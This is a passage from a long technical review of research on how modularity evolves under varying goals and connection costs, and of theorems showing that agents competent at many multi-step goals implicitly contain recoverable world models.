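Sometimes the lines meet at a point that is not modular. For instance, the same-sign goal could alternate with a goal that requires the input (1, −1) to give the output (0, 0). Connecting every input to every output with a strength of ½ satisfies both goals, and evolution would converge quickly on that solution. The pressure towards modules therefore comes from what the goals have in common, and varied goals without a shared modular solution can speed up evolution without producing modules.

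In the linear system, a single matrix can satisfy both goals, whereas no logic circuit with one output can compute both AND and OR at the same time. To better approximate the circuit case, Kashtan and colleagues chose two goals whose modular solutions had slightly different values. The system still became modular, and after each switch it moved a short distance from one modular solution to the other. At any time, a non-modular matrix would have had higher fitness, but it would have been further from the solution to the next goal.

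The penalty on connections depends on their squared strengths, so two weak connections are penalised less than one strong one. This favours non-modular solutions under a fixed goal. A flat penalty for each connection would have the opposite effect. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) explain modularity by penalties on connections in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*.

### Faster evolution under changing goals

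Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon found in 2007 that populations evolved faster under modularly varying goals than under a fixed goal, even though they had to readapt after each switch. They measured the median number of generations a population needed to reach a perfect solution from random genomes, and divided the time under a fixed goal by the time under modularly varying goals. This speedup was larger for harder problems. Kashtan told Scitizen that under a fixed goal each successive improvement took longer than the last, so even logical functions of a few variables could take many thousands of generations to evolve.

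For logic circuits, the speed-up from varying goals grew roughly as the time needed under a fixed goal raised to the power 0.7. If one problem takes ten times as long as another under a fixed goal, its speed-up is about five times as large, so it takes only about twice as long under varying goals.

The solvable model accounts for part of this. Under a fixed goal, the matrix quickly reaches a long, nearly level ridge of good solutions and then moves slowly along it. Under the other goal, the same ridge is a steep slope. In the two-input case with ε = 0.01, rapid switching raises the slowest rate of change from 0.02 to 2.02, about a hundredfold.

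Unlike the linear model, logic circuits also have dead ends. A circuit that always outputs 0 is right on 12 of the 16 inputs under G1, and many small changes to it would lower its score. Under G2 it is right on only 4, so switching goals removes the advantage that kept it in the population.

The benefit is less general than the 2007 result might suggest. *The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025) simulated gene networks that had to produce target patterns, and compared static targets with 105 pairs of alternating ones. Alternating the targets raised populations' best fitness for some pairs and lowered it for others, with no overall trend, but it raised the average fitness within populations.

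Petak and colleagues examined 15 of the pairs more closely. In the pair where alternation helped most, evolution towards the first target left the population on a slope for the second, where many mutations improved fitness. In the pair where it did most harm, the population was stuck on a wide plateau of low fitness, where almost no mutation changed fitness. This fits the solvable model, in which switching helps because a ridge for one goal is a slope for the other. It doesn't directly test the 2007 claim, because Petak and colleagues compared the fitness that populations reached rather than the time to a perfect solution, and did not build their targets from separate sub-goals.

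Evolution under varying goals can also prepare a population for goals it has never faced. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved logic circuits and simulated RNA molecules under changing combinations of the same sub-goals, and these populations then adapted rapidly to new combinations. This result comes closest of these to the traveller who can decide to visit the museum without relearning the city.

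### Sub-goal modules and world models

According to *Evolution of Modularity*, the modularity of a system evolves to match the modularity of its environment. Kashtan and colleagues similarly describe evolved modularity as an internal representation of the modularity in the world. "Environment" here means the goal, so neither description implies that the circuits had acquired world models. The logic circuits had no surroundings apart from their inputs and the function they had to compute, and their outputs had no effect on later inputs. The circuits therefore had no consequences of actions to predict, and so no transition probabilities to estimate.

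An XOR module is stored somewhat independently of the goals, since the same module serves both, but its content still depends on the goals that shaped it. The first module's output shows whether x and y differ but not which of them is 1, so it would be of little use for a new goal such as x AND w. Similarly, the output of a module for the left half of the retina shows whether there is an object but not which pattern it was. Parter and colleagues found that circuits adapted rapidly to new combinations of familiar sub-goals, which does not show that the circuits had information for unfamiliar sub-goals.

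The delivery robot could have modules of this kind without having a map. It might use one routine for fetching the key and another for carrying a crate to the station, and combine them in dozens of errands. Each routine could include its own record of the streets it uses, as each route table did. Dividing a network by sub-goal can even spread knowledge of the town across several modules, whereas a world model would bring it together.

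Goal-conditioned policies also differ from Kashtan and Alon's circuits in how they take on a new goal. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* points out that modularly varying goals require genetic changes after each switch, and contrasts this with a scenario in which one genotype must produce different patterns under different conditions. A goal-conditioned policy is closer to the second scenario, because its parameters stay the same when it is given a new goal. While pursuing a goal, it gains nothing from being easy to rewire, the advantage that preserved the modules in Kashtan and Alon's circuits. Training that switches between goals over time might still favour networks that are easy to adjust, but training on all the goals together favours them less.

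The varying-goals account could apply to world models if all the goals shared the sub-problem of predicting what follows from each action. This is plausible for the robot, whose errands all take place in the same town. But in the simulations, Kashtan and Alon chose the sub-problems and built them into the goals, and none involved predicting the effects of an action. To extend the result to world models, one would first have to show that an agent must make such predictions to do well at many goals.

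## Other causes of modularity, and tests of the varying-goals account

Kashtan and Alon's simulations leave open whether varying goals are necessary or sufficient for modularity. Later simulations suggest they are neither. Some networks became modular under a fixed goal, and others stayed non-modular although their goals kept changing.

### A cost on connections

In a 2013 study, Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved small neural networks on a version of the retina task, starting with the goal that requires an object in both halves of the image. In one condition they selected only for performance, and in the other they also penalised connections. Selecting for performance alone produced non-modular networks, as in Kashtan and Alon's fixed-goal condition, whereas penalising connections as well produced networks with a separate module for each half.

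Clune and colleagues then changed the goal once, so that networks had to report whether at least one half contained an object. The modular networks adapted faster than the non-modular ones, even though this change of goal had played no part in making them modular. When the researchers combined the penalty on connections with repeated switching between the two goals, modularity and performance both rose further.

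Penalizing connections counteracts the process that destroys modules under a fixed goal. Suppose a mutation adds a connection between two modules and raises a network's score by 0.005. Selection would normally keep the connection, but removes it if each connection lowers the score by 0.01. This penalty is a fixed amount per connection, unlike the squared penalty in Kashtan and colleagues' solvable model.

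Having fewer connections can by itself raise a network's modularity score, Q. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, generated random networks of ten nodes and searched for the division of each network that gave the highest Q. The average was 0.28 for networks with 20 connections and 0.14 for networks with 50, because a small number of connections easily forms clusters by chance. The difference vanished once the score was adjusted for the number of connections. A rise in raw Q under a connection cost may therefore mean only that the networks have fewer connections. This doesn't explain the retina result, since chance clusters would not line up with the two halves of the image.

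Espinosa-Soto also simulated the evolution of gene networks and analysed real ones, and concluded that sparseness is neither necessary nor sufficient for their modularity. Sparseness did, however, amplify the effect of other kinds of selection that favoured modules. This fits the finding that a connection cost and varying goals together produced more modularity than the cost alone.

Gradual search may not find a modular design even if it is the best one available, so better performance may not explain modularity, though it might seem a simpler explanation than a cost. *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (Tosh, 2016) used a task in which networks had to respond strongly to 100 of 256 inputs and weakly to the rest. Earlier work by Tosh and McNally had fixed the wiring in advance and found that, among networks of 145 nodes, a modular design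 outperformed two non-modular ones. When Tosh let the wiring evolve by small mutations, every version of the simulation ended with non-modular networks. Evolution got stuck on reasonably good designs from which no small step led towards the better, modular one. Copying an existing piece of network, a much larger step, seemed to offer a workable route.

### Adding a new task while keeping the old one

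*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* simulates a different pressure, where each network must do two things without any rewiring in between.

The simulated networks had ten genes that switched one another on and off until they settled into a stable pattern. Selection favoured one pattern for the first 500 generations. For the next 1,500 generations, it favoured networks that could produce both this pattern and a second one, each from its own starting conditions. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states.

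Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example, the normalised score rose from −0.1 to 0.7, and the network split into the five genes that kept their state and the five that changed. Connections between the two groups tend to interfere, either by disrupting a gene that must keep its state in both patterns or by holding in place a gene that must change. Selection therefore removes these connections.

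The modules lasted for at least 10,000 further generations because selection for both patterns never stops, whereas modules that evolve under switching goals disappear once the switching ends. Adding a third pattern produced more and smaller modules. But modularity did not increase when all ten genes differed between the two patterns, even though every population evolved networks that could produce both. In that case no genes stayed the same, so there were none to separate from the genes that changed.

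A goal-conditioned policy also stays the same across goals, so this result suggests that training on many goals together could favour modules too, through interference. For the delivery robot, the streets stay the same across errands while the route changes, so a similar division might separate the map from the errand. The simulation doesn't show this, however, because the part that stayed constant was a fixed output and the networks didn't have to predict the effects of an action.

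### Different goals in different places

Goals can also vary across a population without varying for any one lineage. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009), Kashtan, Parter and colleagues evolved NAND circuits in four localities of 1,000 circuits each. A tenth of each local population migrated every generation. Every goal had the form f(x, y) AND g(w, z), where f and g were each either XOR or its opposite, EQ, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal.

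In some runs all four localities had the same goal, and in others each had a different combination of XOR and EQ. The researchers also ran both versions with extinctions, in which they wiped out one randomly chosen locality every 100 generations and let migrants from its neighbours recolonise it. The average normalised modularity scores were:

| Goals | No extinctions | Extinctions |
|---|---|---|
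| Same in every locality | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Different in each locality | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Neither different goals nor extinctions had much effect alone. Without extinctions, each locality evolved its own specialists, and migrants could rarely compete with them. A surviving lineage successfully moved to another locality less than once in 10,000 generations, so in practice it faced a single fixed goal. With extinctions, a surviving lineage moved about once every 260 generations, usually into a locality that had just become empty.

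Modular circuits could take over an empty locality quickly, because a migrant with the right module for x and y could combine genes with a migrant from elsewhere that had the right module for w and z, and produce a good circuit in one step. Modules also evolved in runs without this mixing, where one or two mutations could turn an XOR module into an EQ module. Selection favoured the modular circuits even though they used one more gate on average than the non-modular ones, which permanently lowered their fitness by a small amount.

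Extinction is thus more a way of making varying goals matter than a competing explanation. Similarly, four robots that each run one errand have varied goals as a group, but none of them faces the pressure that varied goals are supposed to create. For that pressure to arise, the same network, or its descendants, must face the different goals.

### Alternating targets that produced no modules

Shin and MacCarthy (2015), in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, modelled hosts and parasites in which each population's goal depended on the other population. The parasites mimic their hosts, as cuckoo finches imitate the eggs of the birds whose nests they use. Each population had 200 networks of ten genes. A parasite did well if its pattern of gene activity resembled that of a randomly chosen host, and a host did well if its pattern differed from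 that of a randomly chosen parasite.

Under strong selection, the host and parasite populations both soon began alternating between one pattern and its approximate inverse. Whenever the parasites caught up, the hosts flipped their pattern, and the parasites then had to flip theirs. The targets kept changing, but modularity did not rise under any combination of settings Shin and MacCarthy tried.

The networks adapted quickly in another way. A mutation in any one of many connections could flip all or nearly all of the pattern. After a connection was used this way, it usually lost that ability, but another connection gained it. Fast adaptation therefore does not require modules, and selecting for it may produce some other arrangement.

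An inversion of this kind leaves few or no genes unchanged, and *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* found no increase in modularity when every gene changed. Shin and MacCarthy tested whether this was why modularity had not risen in their simulation by having only half of the genes take part in the contest. Modularity still did not rise. They then built models that mixed features of their own simulation and the earlier one. The two simulations differed in whether gene activity was graded or all-or-nothing, whether the targets came in turn or together, and whether the networks faced mutations or disturbances in their starting conditions. None of the mixed models became more modular, although the researchers reproduced the earlier result with the earlier model. They suspect that the kind of disturbance matters most, and conclude that modularity evolves only under very specific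 conditions.

They also tried Kashtan and Alon's own pair of goals, again with ten-gene networks instead of logic circuits. The goal switched every 50 generations between the AND and OR combinations of the two XOR problems. Some connections became lasting switch points, where a mutation would move the network towards the other goal, but modularity did not increase.

This test is weaker evidence against varying goals than it may appear, because average fitness never exceeded 0.75. A network that ignores its inputs can reach that score by always answering 0 under the AND goal, or always answering 1 under the OR goal. So the average network did no better than a constant answer would. Kashtan and Alon's claim is about networks that solve both goals, and these populations may have contained few such networks or none.

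### Bacteria from variable habitats

Simulations don't show whether varying goals explain modularity in real organisms. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) compared the metabolic networks of 117 bacterial species. Each node in these networks is a chemical, and each connection is a reaction that turns one chemical into another. The study sorted the species into six classes by how variable their surroundings are, from bacteria that depend on a host (least variable) to soil bacteria (most variable).

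The correlation between modularity and habitat variability was 0.63. Species from variable habitats also tend to have larger networks, and controlling for size reduced the correlation to 0.24. Cutting every network down to 60 chemicals instead gave a correlation of 0.59. Three of the six classes had five species or fewer each, so the result depends mostly on the contrast between 35 host-dependent species and 70 species from two classes with more variable habitats.

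Two related bacteria illustrate how a constant goal might erode modules. *E. coli* moves between its host and the outside world. It sometimes needs to make histidine, sometimes purines and sometimes both, and it keeps the two pathways separate. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and always makes histidine for them. Its purine pathway can therefore rely on a by-product of making histidine, and the two pathways have partly merged.

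Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, used a newer version of the same database to repeat the comparison for 115 of the species. There was effectively no correlation between modularity and habitat variability (rank correlation −0.03).

Takemoto used a different method as well as newer data. Takemoto connected two chemicals only if carbon atoms passed from one to the other, and may have removed a different set of very common chemicals, such as water, before measuring modularity. To separate the effects of the method and the data, Takemoto applied the new method to the older data and found a correlation of 0.31. This is weaker than the association Parter and colleagues reported, so the method may have had some effect, but updating the data removed the remaining association.

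The update gave the typical network about 50 per cent more chemicals and over 60 per cent more connections. In species from variable habitats, many of the new connections joined chemicals that were already in the network, and these species' modularity scores fell the most. In host-dependent species, the additions more often formed new pathways. Takemoto speculates that this difference explains the lost correlation.

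The newer data are more complete, so this comparison no longer gives good support to the claim that species in more variable habitats have more modular metabolism. Takemoto does not rule out an effect, and calls for a better definition of habitat variability. The six classes are a rough measure of how often a species' needs change, and an even rougher measure of whether the new needs combine the same sub-problems in different ways. The *Buchnera* example still holds for one pair of pathways, but it can't establish a general trend.

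### The AI Safety Camp project

In 2022, Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague studied modularity at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, with johnswentworth as their mentor. They wanted to know whether agents' goals are often separate submodules and, if not, whether changing the training could make them so. A separate goal module would be easier to find, inspect and modify.

They first tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment, and failed. Their networks were not modular under either fixed or switching goals, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules. The replication was not exact, since they used a simpler method to choose which networks reproduced, and it did not cover the logic circuits. But if the original result depends on such details, varying goals are a less general cause of modularity than Kashtan and Alon suggested.

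The team had two explanations. Their algorithm might have been unable to find modular solutions, or switching repeatedly between the same two goals might favour a non-modular network that is good at that particular switch. A modular network should have the advantage when the next goal is unfamiliar, so they proposed drawing each goal at random, without repeats, from a large set of goals that share the same sub-problems.

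They also wanted to move from evolution to gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the connection strengths in the direction that reduces the error. In one proposed test, a network takes images of two handwritten digits, x and y, and must output ax + by. The numbers a and b change during training but are never given to the network as inputs.

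A reader of the proposal ran a small version of this test. In the fixed condition, the network always had to output x + y. In the varying condition, a and b changed every ten passes through the training data. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. If the network had separate parts for the two digits, much of the activity should stay the same. The average change was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals. This is suggestive, but there were only about four runs in each condition, some attempts under varying goals failed to learn, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure.

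The task itself also gives less reason to expect modules than it seems to. The network's second-to-last layer had two nodes. For the fixed goal, one node could hold x + y and the other could be useless. Varying a and b requires the two nodes to carry information about both digits, but they do not have to keep the digits apart. If one node holds x + y and the other holds x − y, the network can still produce any answer, because

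ax + by = ½(a + b)(x + y) + ½(a − b)(x − y).

After each change of goal, the network would have to adjust only two final connections, the same number as if each node held one digit. Varied goals therefore force this network to retain more information, but storing the digits separately would not make it easier to adjust.

Modularity was also hard to measure. The team found that a score based on connection strengths and one based on how strongly nodes influence each other seemed to give very different answers for the same kind of network. Daniel Filan, who had helped to find modularity in modern image networks, reported that repeating the analysis with another measure found no more modularity than chance would produce. In simple retina networks, the team found that small changes to the connection strengths seemed to damage modular solutions less than tangled ones, which gives some support to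 the idea that modular solutions are broad.

None of these tests directly addressed the question about goals. The nearest thing to a goal module in a retina network is the part that computes AND or OR. The team outlined a better test, in which an agent in a small two-dimensional world would pursue changing objectives that all required the same navigation skills. Researchers could then look for a distinct part of the network that held the current objective. The team called this a vague idea that was still many months away.

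### Conditions that the positive results share

In all the simulations that produced modules, the task had parts that a network could handle almost independently, such as the two halves of the retina. Connections between those parts were also a disadvantage, for reasons that differed between simulations. Clune and colleagues penalized connections directly. In the gene networks that had to produce two patterns, connections between the parts interfered with one pattern or the other. Under varying goals, these connections slowed adaptation after a switch, which mattered only if the same lineage had to face the different goals. The search also had to be able to find networks that were both modular and good at the task, as the failures in Tosh's simulations show.

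An agent that learns many goals in one environment may well have a task with separable parts, because predicting an action's effects is a different problem from choosing a goal. It is less clear what would discourage connections between those parts. If the agent trains on all its goals together, it doesn't have to readjust after each switch, so the pressure against connections would have to come from interference or from a penalty on them. Many training methods penalise connection strengths, but a common version penalises their squares, and in Kashtan and colleagues' solvable model that kind of penalty favoured spreading connections across modules.

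## Competence at many goals fixes a model of the environment's dynamics

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent performs well enough on a large enough set of goals, the transition probabilities of its environment can be worked out from its choices, to within a known error. This holds whatever the agent's design or training, whereas simulated evolution can only show what a particular search tends to produce. The proof makes no assumptions about modules or how the agent stores information, so it concerns only independence in content.

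Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent able to handle many multi-step goals must learn a model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. This contradicts a well-known argument that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made in 1991. He held that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them.

### The environments, goals and agents that the theorem covers

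The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other. The agent's policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise.

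To meet the simplest goals, the agent must bring about one of a set of states, perhaps while taking a particular action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, and the whole sequence fails if a sub-goal that must come true at the next step does not. An either-or goal joins several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

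Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how difficult the repair is and how hard engineers are to find, so to choose well, the robot has to act as if it knew which course is more likely to succeed. The proof depends on choices of this kind.

The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of achieving the goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. δ therefore limits regret on each goal separately.

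### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

The ferry in the delivery robot's town lands at the east quay with probability 0.3. Suppose an observer doesn't know this number, but can give the robot any goal and see what it does first. The observer asks the robot to do one of two things:

- turn left now, then board the ferry ten times and land at the east quay at most *r* times;
- turn right now, then board the ferry ten times and land at the east quay more than *r* times.

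The turn has no other purpose than to reveal which option the robot is pursuing. After turning, the robot must go to the dock, board, return from wherever it lands and board again. It can always get back eventually, and the goal sets no deadline for the return, so the only thing that can go wrong is where the ferry lands. The best chance of achieving each option is therefore the chance that ten independent crossings, each with probability 0.3, produce the required number of landings:

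| *r* | At most *r* landings | More than *r* landings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | right |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | left |

As the observer raises *r* from zero, a perfect robot turns right until *r* reaches 3 and turns left from then on. It turns right at 2 because more than two landings are at least as likely as not, so the probability of a landing must be at least 0.259. It turns left at 3 because at most three landings are at least as likely as not, so the probability must be at most 0.355. The observer can estimate the probability as 0.3 by dividing 3 by the ten crossings.

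Raising *r* moves the threshold, as changing the prize did in the earlier gamble. The observer never has to watch a crossing, because the first turn is the only behaviour the method uses.

The assumptions exclude other explanations for the switch. If the ferry sometimes left the robot on an island with no way back, the robot might prefer one option for reasons mostly unrelated to the east quay. If the odds changed with the tide, there would be no single probability to recover. And if the robot could not tell the quays apart, it would not know when to stop trying for more landings at one of them, which can matter for goals that combine several destinations.

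The observer must also know that the robot is competent. The observer can learn about the ferry from the list of turns only because the robot would succeed at these goals in this town. If the robot had learned about a different ferry, the observer would infer the wrong answer about this one from the same list.

### The error bound

Let p be the true probability of some transition and p̂ the estimate that the observer recovers. Theorem 1 states that

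|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Here n is the greatest goal depth at which the agent is competent, and δ is its regret bound. The error shrinks as the agent becomes competent at deeper goals or comes closer to the best possible performance.

The depth n counts sub-goals, not trials. Each crossing adds two sub-goals, boarding the ferry and then landing in the right kind of place, and the first turn adds one more, so ten crossings have a depth of 21. For a perfect robot and a probability of 0.3, the bound is √(0.42/20), or about 0.145. The range the observer found in the example is much tighter, with ends 0.041 and 0.055 away from 0.3.

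The bound is loose because it has to cover bad agents as well as good ones. If δ is 0.1, the robot may turn the wrong way when the two options are almost equally good, so a switch at 3 could mean a true probability anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.365. If δ is 0.5, the robot may take an option that is half as likely to succeed as the other. With a true probability of 0.3, it could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the observer's estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The theorem's error bound in that case is about 0.205.

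When δ is small and n is large, the error in the recovered environment model falls roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. For a nearly perfect agent, this is faster than the general bound implies.

Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 whatever the probability, the observer needs 100 trials from a perfect agent and 1,000 from an agent with a δ of 0.9. Richens and colleagues infer that even an agent that usually fails at long goals must have learned an accurate model, if its regret stays below 1. This is less surprising than it sounds, because one of the two options in the ferry goals always has at least an even chance of success. An agent with a δ of 0.9 must therefore still succeed at least one time in 20, even at a depth of 2,001.

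The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. Suppose the ferry sinks once in 1,000 crossings. In 100 crossings, the chance of no sinking is about 0.905, so a perfect robot behaves as it would if sinking were impossible. The observer would need 693 crossings before the robot chose differently in the two cases. An agent can therefore meet a strict standard on fairly deep goals without having learned that a one-in-a-thousand accident can happen.

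Depth is also a poor measure of how complicated these goals are, because it counts only the longest sequence of steps. Ten crossings can produce 1,024 sequences of hits and misses. For an *r* of 3, the "at most" option joins 176 of them and the "more than" option joins the other 848, yet the depth is still 21. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, since the number of sequences grows exponentially and an either-or goal may join any selection of them.

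Richens and colleagues' proof uses only a small part of this set. For each transition, it requires competence at one family of goals, with one member for each value of *r*. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call these goals unnatural, since success at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The objection is fair if the theorem is meant to describe the goals that people give to machines. It doesn't affect the proof's validity, and an agent that could follow any instruction of this type would have to handle the unnatural ones too.

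### Why one-step goals leave the probabilities open

The formula in Theorem 1 divides by zero at a depth of 1, so it gives no information there. That could be a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues examined agents whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Theorem 2 shows that knowing the optimal policy for every such goal does not narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

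Suppose the town has a red ferry and a blue one, and the robot's goal is to be at the east quay at the next step. If a perfect robot boards the red ferry, that ferry must be at least as likely as the blue one to land there. But both chances might be 0.9, or both might be 0.01. In general, for any value between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which every action has that same chance of leading to a given state. Every list of choices is optimal there, so an observer who has seen the robot's choices for all one-step goals still can't rule out any value for that chance.

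The ten-crossing goals avoid this because both options involve the same ferry and depend on the same unknown probability. The robot's choice therefore shows whether that probability is above or below a threshold that the observer can calculate. A one-step goal instead compares two unknown probabilities.

The robot's choice between the ferries is still evidence about each ferry's chance. If an observer initially thought every pair of chances equally likely, seeing the robot board the red ferry would raise their average estimate for that ferry from 1/2 to 2/3. But Theorem 2 is about what can be guaranteed from the robot's choices, and they don't guarantee anything about either number alone.

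By Theorem 2, a robot can be perfect at every one-step goal while knowing only which action is best for each. If understanding means a model of the transition probabilities, the theorem is a counterexample to the claim that there is "no capability without understanding", which appears in a summary for general readers published under the earlier title *General agents need world models*.

### How much a single goal reveals

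Harwood and colleagues calculated how much information the optimal policy for one goal provides about an environment's dynamics. In their setup, an observer at first considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely, then learns which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal for a single reward function that depends only on the state. The observer gains exactly N log₂ M bits of information, where N is the number of states and M is the number of actions.

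With three states and two actions, for instance, there are eight possible policies. Almost every environment has a single best policy, and each policy is best in exactly one eighth of the environments. Learning which policy is best therefore gives three bits of information about the environment. The shares are equal because swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, and the swap can be undone. The shares are the same for any reward function that isn't constant across states.

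An environment with 20 states and five actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities (20 × 5 × 19). The optimal policy for one reward function provides about 46 bits of information on all of them together, or roughly a fortieth of a bit for each. The optimal policy for another reward function can add at most another 46 bits, since there are only 5²⁰ possible policies.

The result also covers an agent that optimizes only for the next step, provided it might start in any state. Such an agent's policy conveys the full 46 bits without limiting any single probability, because all the information is about which actions are better than others.

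Recovering the whole environment by the ferry method with ten trials would take ten either-or goals for each of the 1,900 probabilities, or 19,000 in total. Richens and colleagues note that an observer can search by halving the range of *r* each time, which would reduce the total to about 7,600. The agent's choice for each goal reveals one bit about one transition. The full map from goals to actions determines the environment's dynamics, but the agent's behaviour for one goal may reveal very little about them.

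### The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

Richens and colleagues describe their method as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from an environment and a policy, as when someone who knows the town watches a driver and guesses the destination. The new method infers the environment from a policy and its goals.

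As the gamble showed, an observer who knows neither what an agent believes nor what it wants can't separate the two, so inferring either one requires knowing the other. Even then, a single case is usually not enough. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the ambiguity that remains when an observer tries to infer a reward from behaviour in one environment. Some of it is superficial, because the same preferences can be written as different rewards. The rest is real, and they remove it by observing the agent in several environments. If the observer can choose the environments, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision. In a simple maze, their method did much better than methods that used one environment.

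Varying the environment helps inverse reinforcement learning identify an agent's goal, and Theorem 1 similarly uses varied goals to identify the environment. But inverse reinforcement learning is normally used to find what the agent wants, whereas Theorem 1 recovers facts about the world outside it. Richens and colleagues mention that with a changed version of their competence assumption, the method would instead recover the agent's own model, which might be wrong.

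### Information in the policy and its use by the agent

Richens and colleagues use the same fixed, untrained procedure for every agent and environment that meet their assumptions, so the procedure itself contains no facts about the particular environment it recovers. This gives it an advantage over probing, a common technique for finding world models inside neural networks. In probing, researchers train a small extra model, called a probe, to read some fact about the environment from a network's internal activity. When a probe succeeds, it can be unclear how much of the knowledge was in the network and how much the probe learned during its own training.

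Probes have the advantage that they can find knowledge an agent fails to act on. A robot might know the ferry's odds perfectly and still choose badly because it makes planning mistakes. It would then violate the competence assumption, so we couldn't use Theorem 1 to infer what it had learned.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their definition of a world model makes this caution necessary. Suppose a robot stored 19,000 entries, one for each goal in the count above, and looked up the first turn for whichever goal it received. It would give the observer everything the method requires, although it would need many more entries for later moves to meet the competence assumption. The information about the ferry would be spread over ten entries, none of which contains a probability.

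The theorem also doesn't imply that engineers should build an explicit model. Richens and colleagues argue that it removes a main reason for avoiding one, since a general agent has to learn the dynamics anyway. This is a reasonable point about difficulty, because if an environment's dynamics are too complex to learn, no training method will produce an agent that performs well on all deep goals there. But an agent trained without an explicit model can meet the theorem's conditions just as well as one trained with it. The theorem covers only the environment in which the agent is competent, and Richens and colleagues note that adapting to changed environments requires causal knowledge as well.

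### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state, so that reaching a chosen state took some skill. They trained ten agents on each of 11 amounts of random behaviour, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps.

They used a simpler version of the method that compares runs of successes with runs of failures. In the ferry example, the observer would ask the robot to choose between missing the east quay ten times in a row, which has a chance of 0.028, and landing there *k* times in a row. The chance of the second option is 0.3 for one landing, 0.09 for two and 0.027 for three, so a perfect robot switches to the misses when *k* reaches 3. Solving for the landing probability that would make the two runs about equally likely gives an estimate of 0.28.

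Even the best policy can be very unlikely to achieve these goals. For example, it would miss the east quay 50 times in a row only about once in 56 million attempts. Because regret is relative, an agent that picks the worse of two almost hopeless options may have a regret close to 1.

Every agent in the experiment had a regret of 1 on some goals, at every depth tested. None of them met the assumption of Theorem 1, so it guaranteed nothing about the models the method would recover. The researchers therefore measured average regret over the goals the method used, and average error over the transitions.

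At the greatest goal depths, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.155 for agents trained for 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained for 10,000. For comparison, if an action has five possible outcomes, their average probability is 0.2. The error also fell as agents became able to handle deeper goals with an average regret of 0.04. It fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth, as in the theorem's bound. So the extraction can work even when an agent is competent on average but fails badly at particular goals.

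The appendix on the experiment shows that the agents were model-based, which is an important limit. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and then worked out the best policy for each goal from those estimates. When an agent had to choose between two runs, it compared their probabilities according to its own model. The method used only these choices, but they came from a model that the researchers had built into the agent.

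The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's behaviour. It is not evidence for the more interesting claim that agents develop a model when their designers haven't given them one.

The pattern of errors fits this description. For agents trained for 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 at a depth of 10 to 0.034 at 50, but only to 0.031 at 600. Asking about goals deeper than 50 helped little, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own estimates. Training on twenty times as much data reduced that error by a factor of five, close to the factor of about 4.5 expected when estimating frequencies from a sample that much larger.

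### Models recovered from agents trained without one

Letcher and colleagues, including Richens, later ran a test that comes closer to providing the missing evidence. They trained agents to estimate values directly from experience, with no component for predicting the next state. For each state, action and goal, such an agent stores a Q-value, its estimate of the discounted future reward.

Their extraction method, P-learning, holds the agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the transitions until the two are consistent. This reverses ordinary Q-learning, which adjusts the values until they are consistent with the transitions that the agent experiences. P-learning needs access to the agent's numerical values, its policy and the reward functions, which is more information than the first moves in the ferry example.

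One environment was Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents trained on only four goals, each to bring the fingertip close to a particular point. P-learning recovered very accurate models, which included the speeds of the joints even though no reward depended directly on speed. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered models, for goals the original agents had never faced: reaching a point twice as far from the centre, setting the joints at given angles, and moving them at given speeds. In Reacher itself, these policies performed almost as well as the best possible ones.

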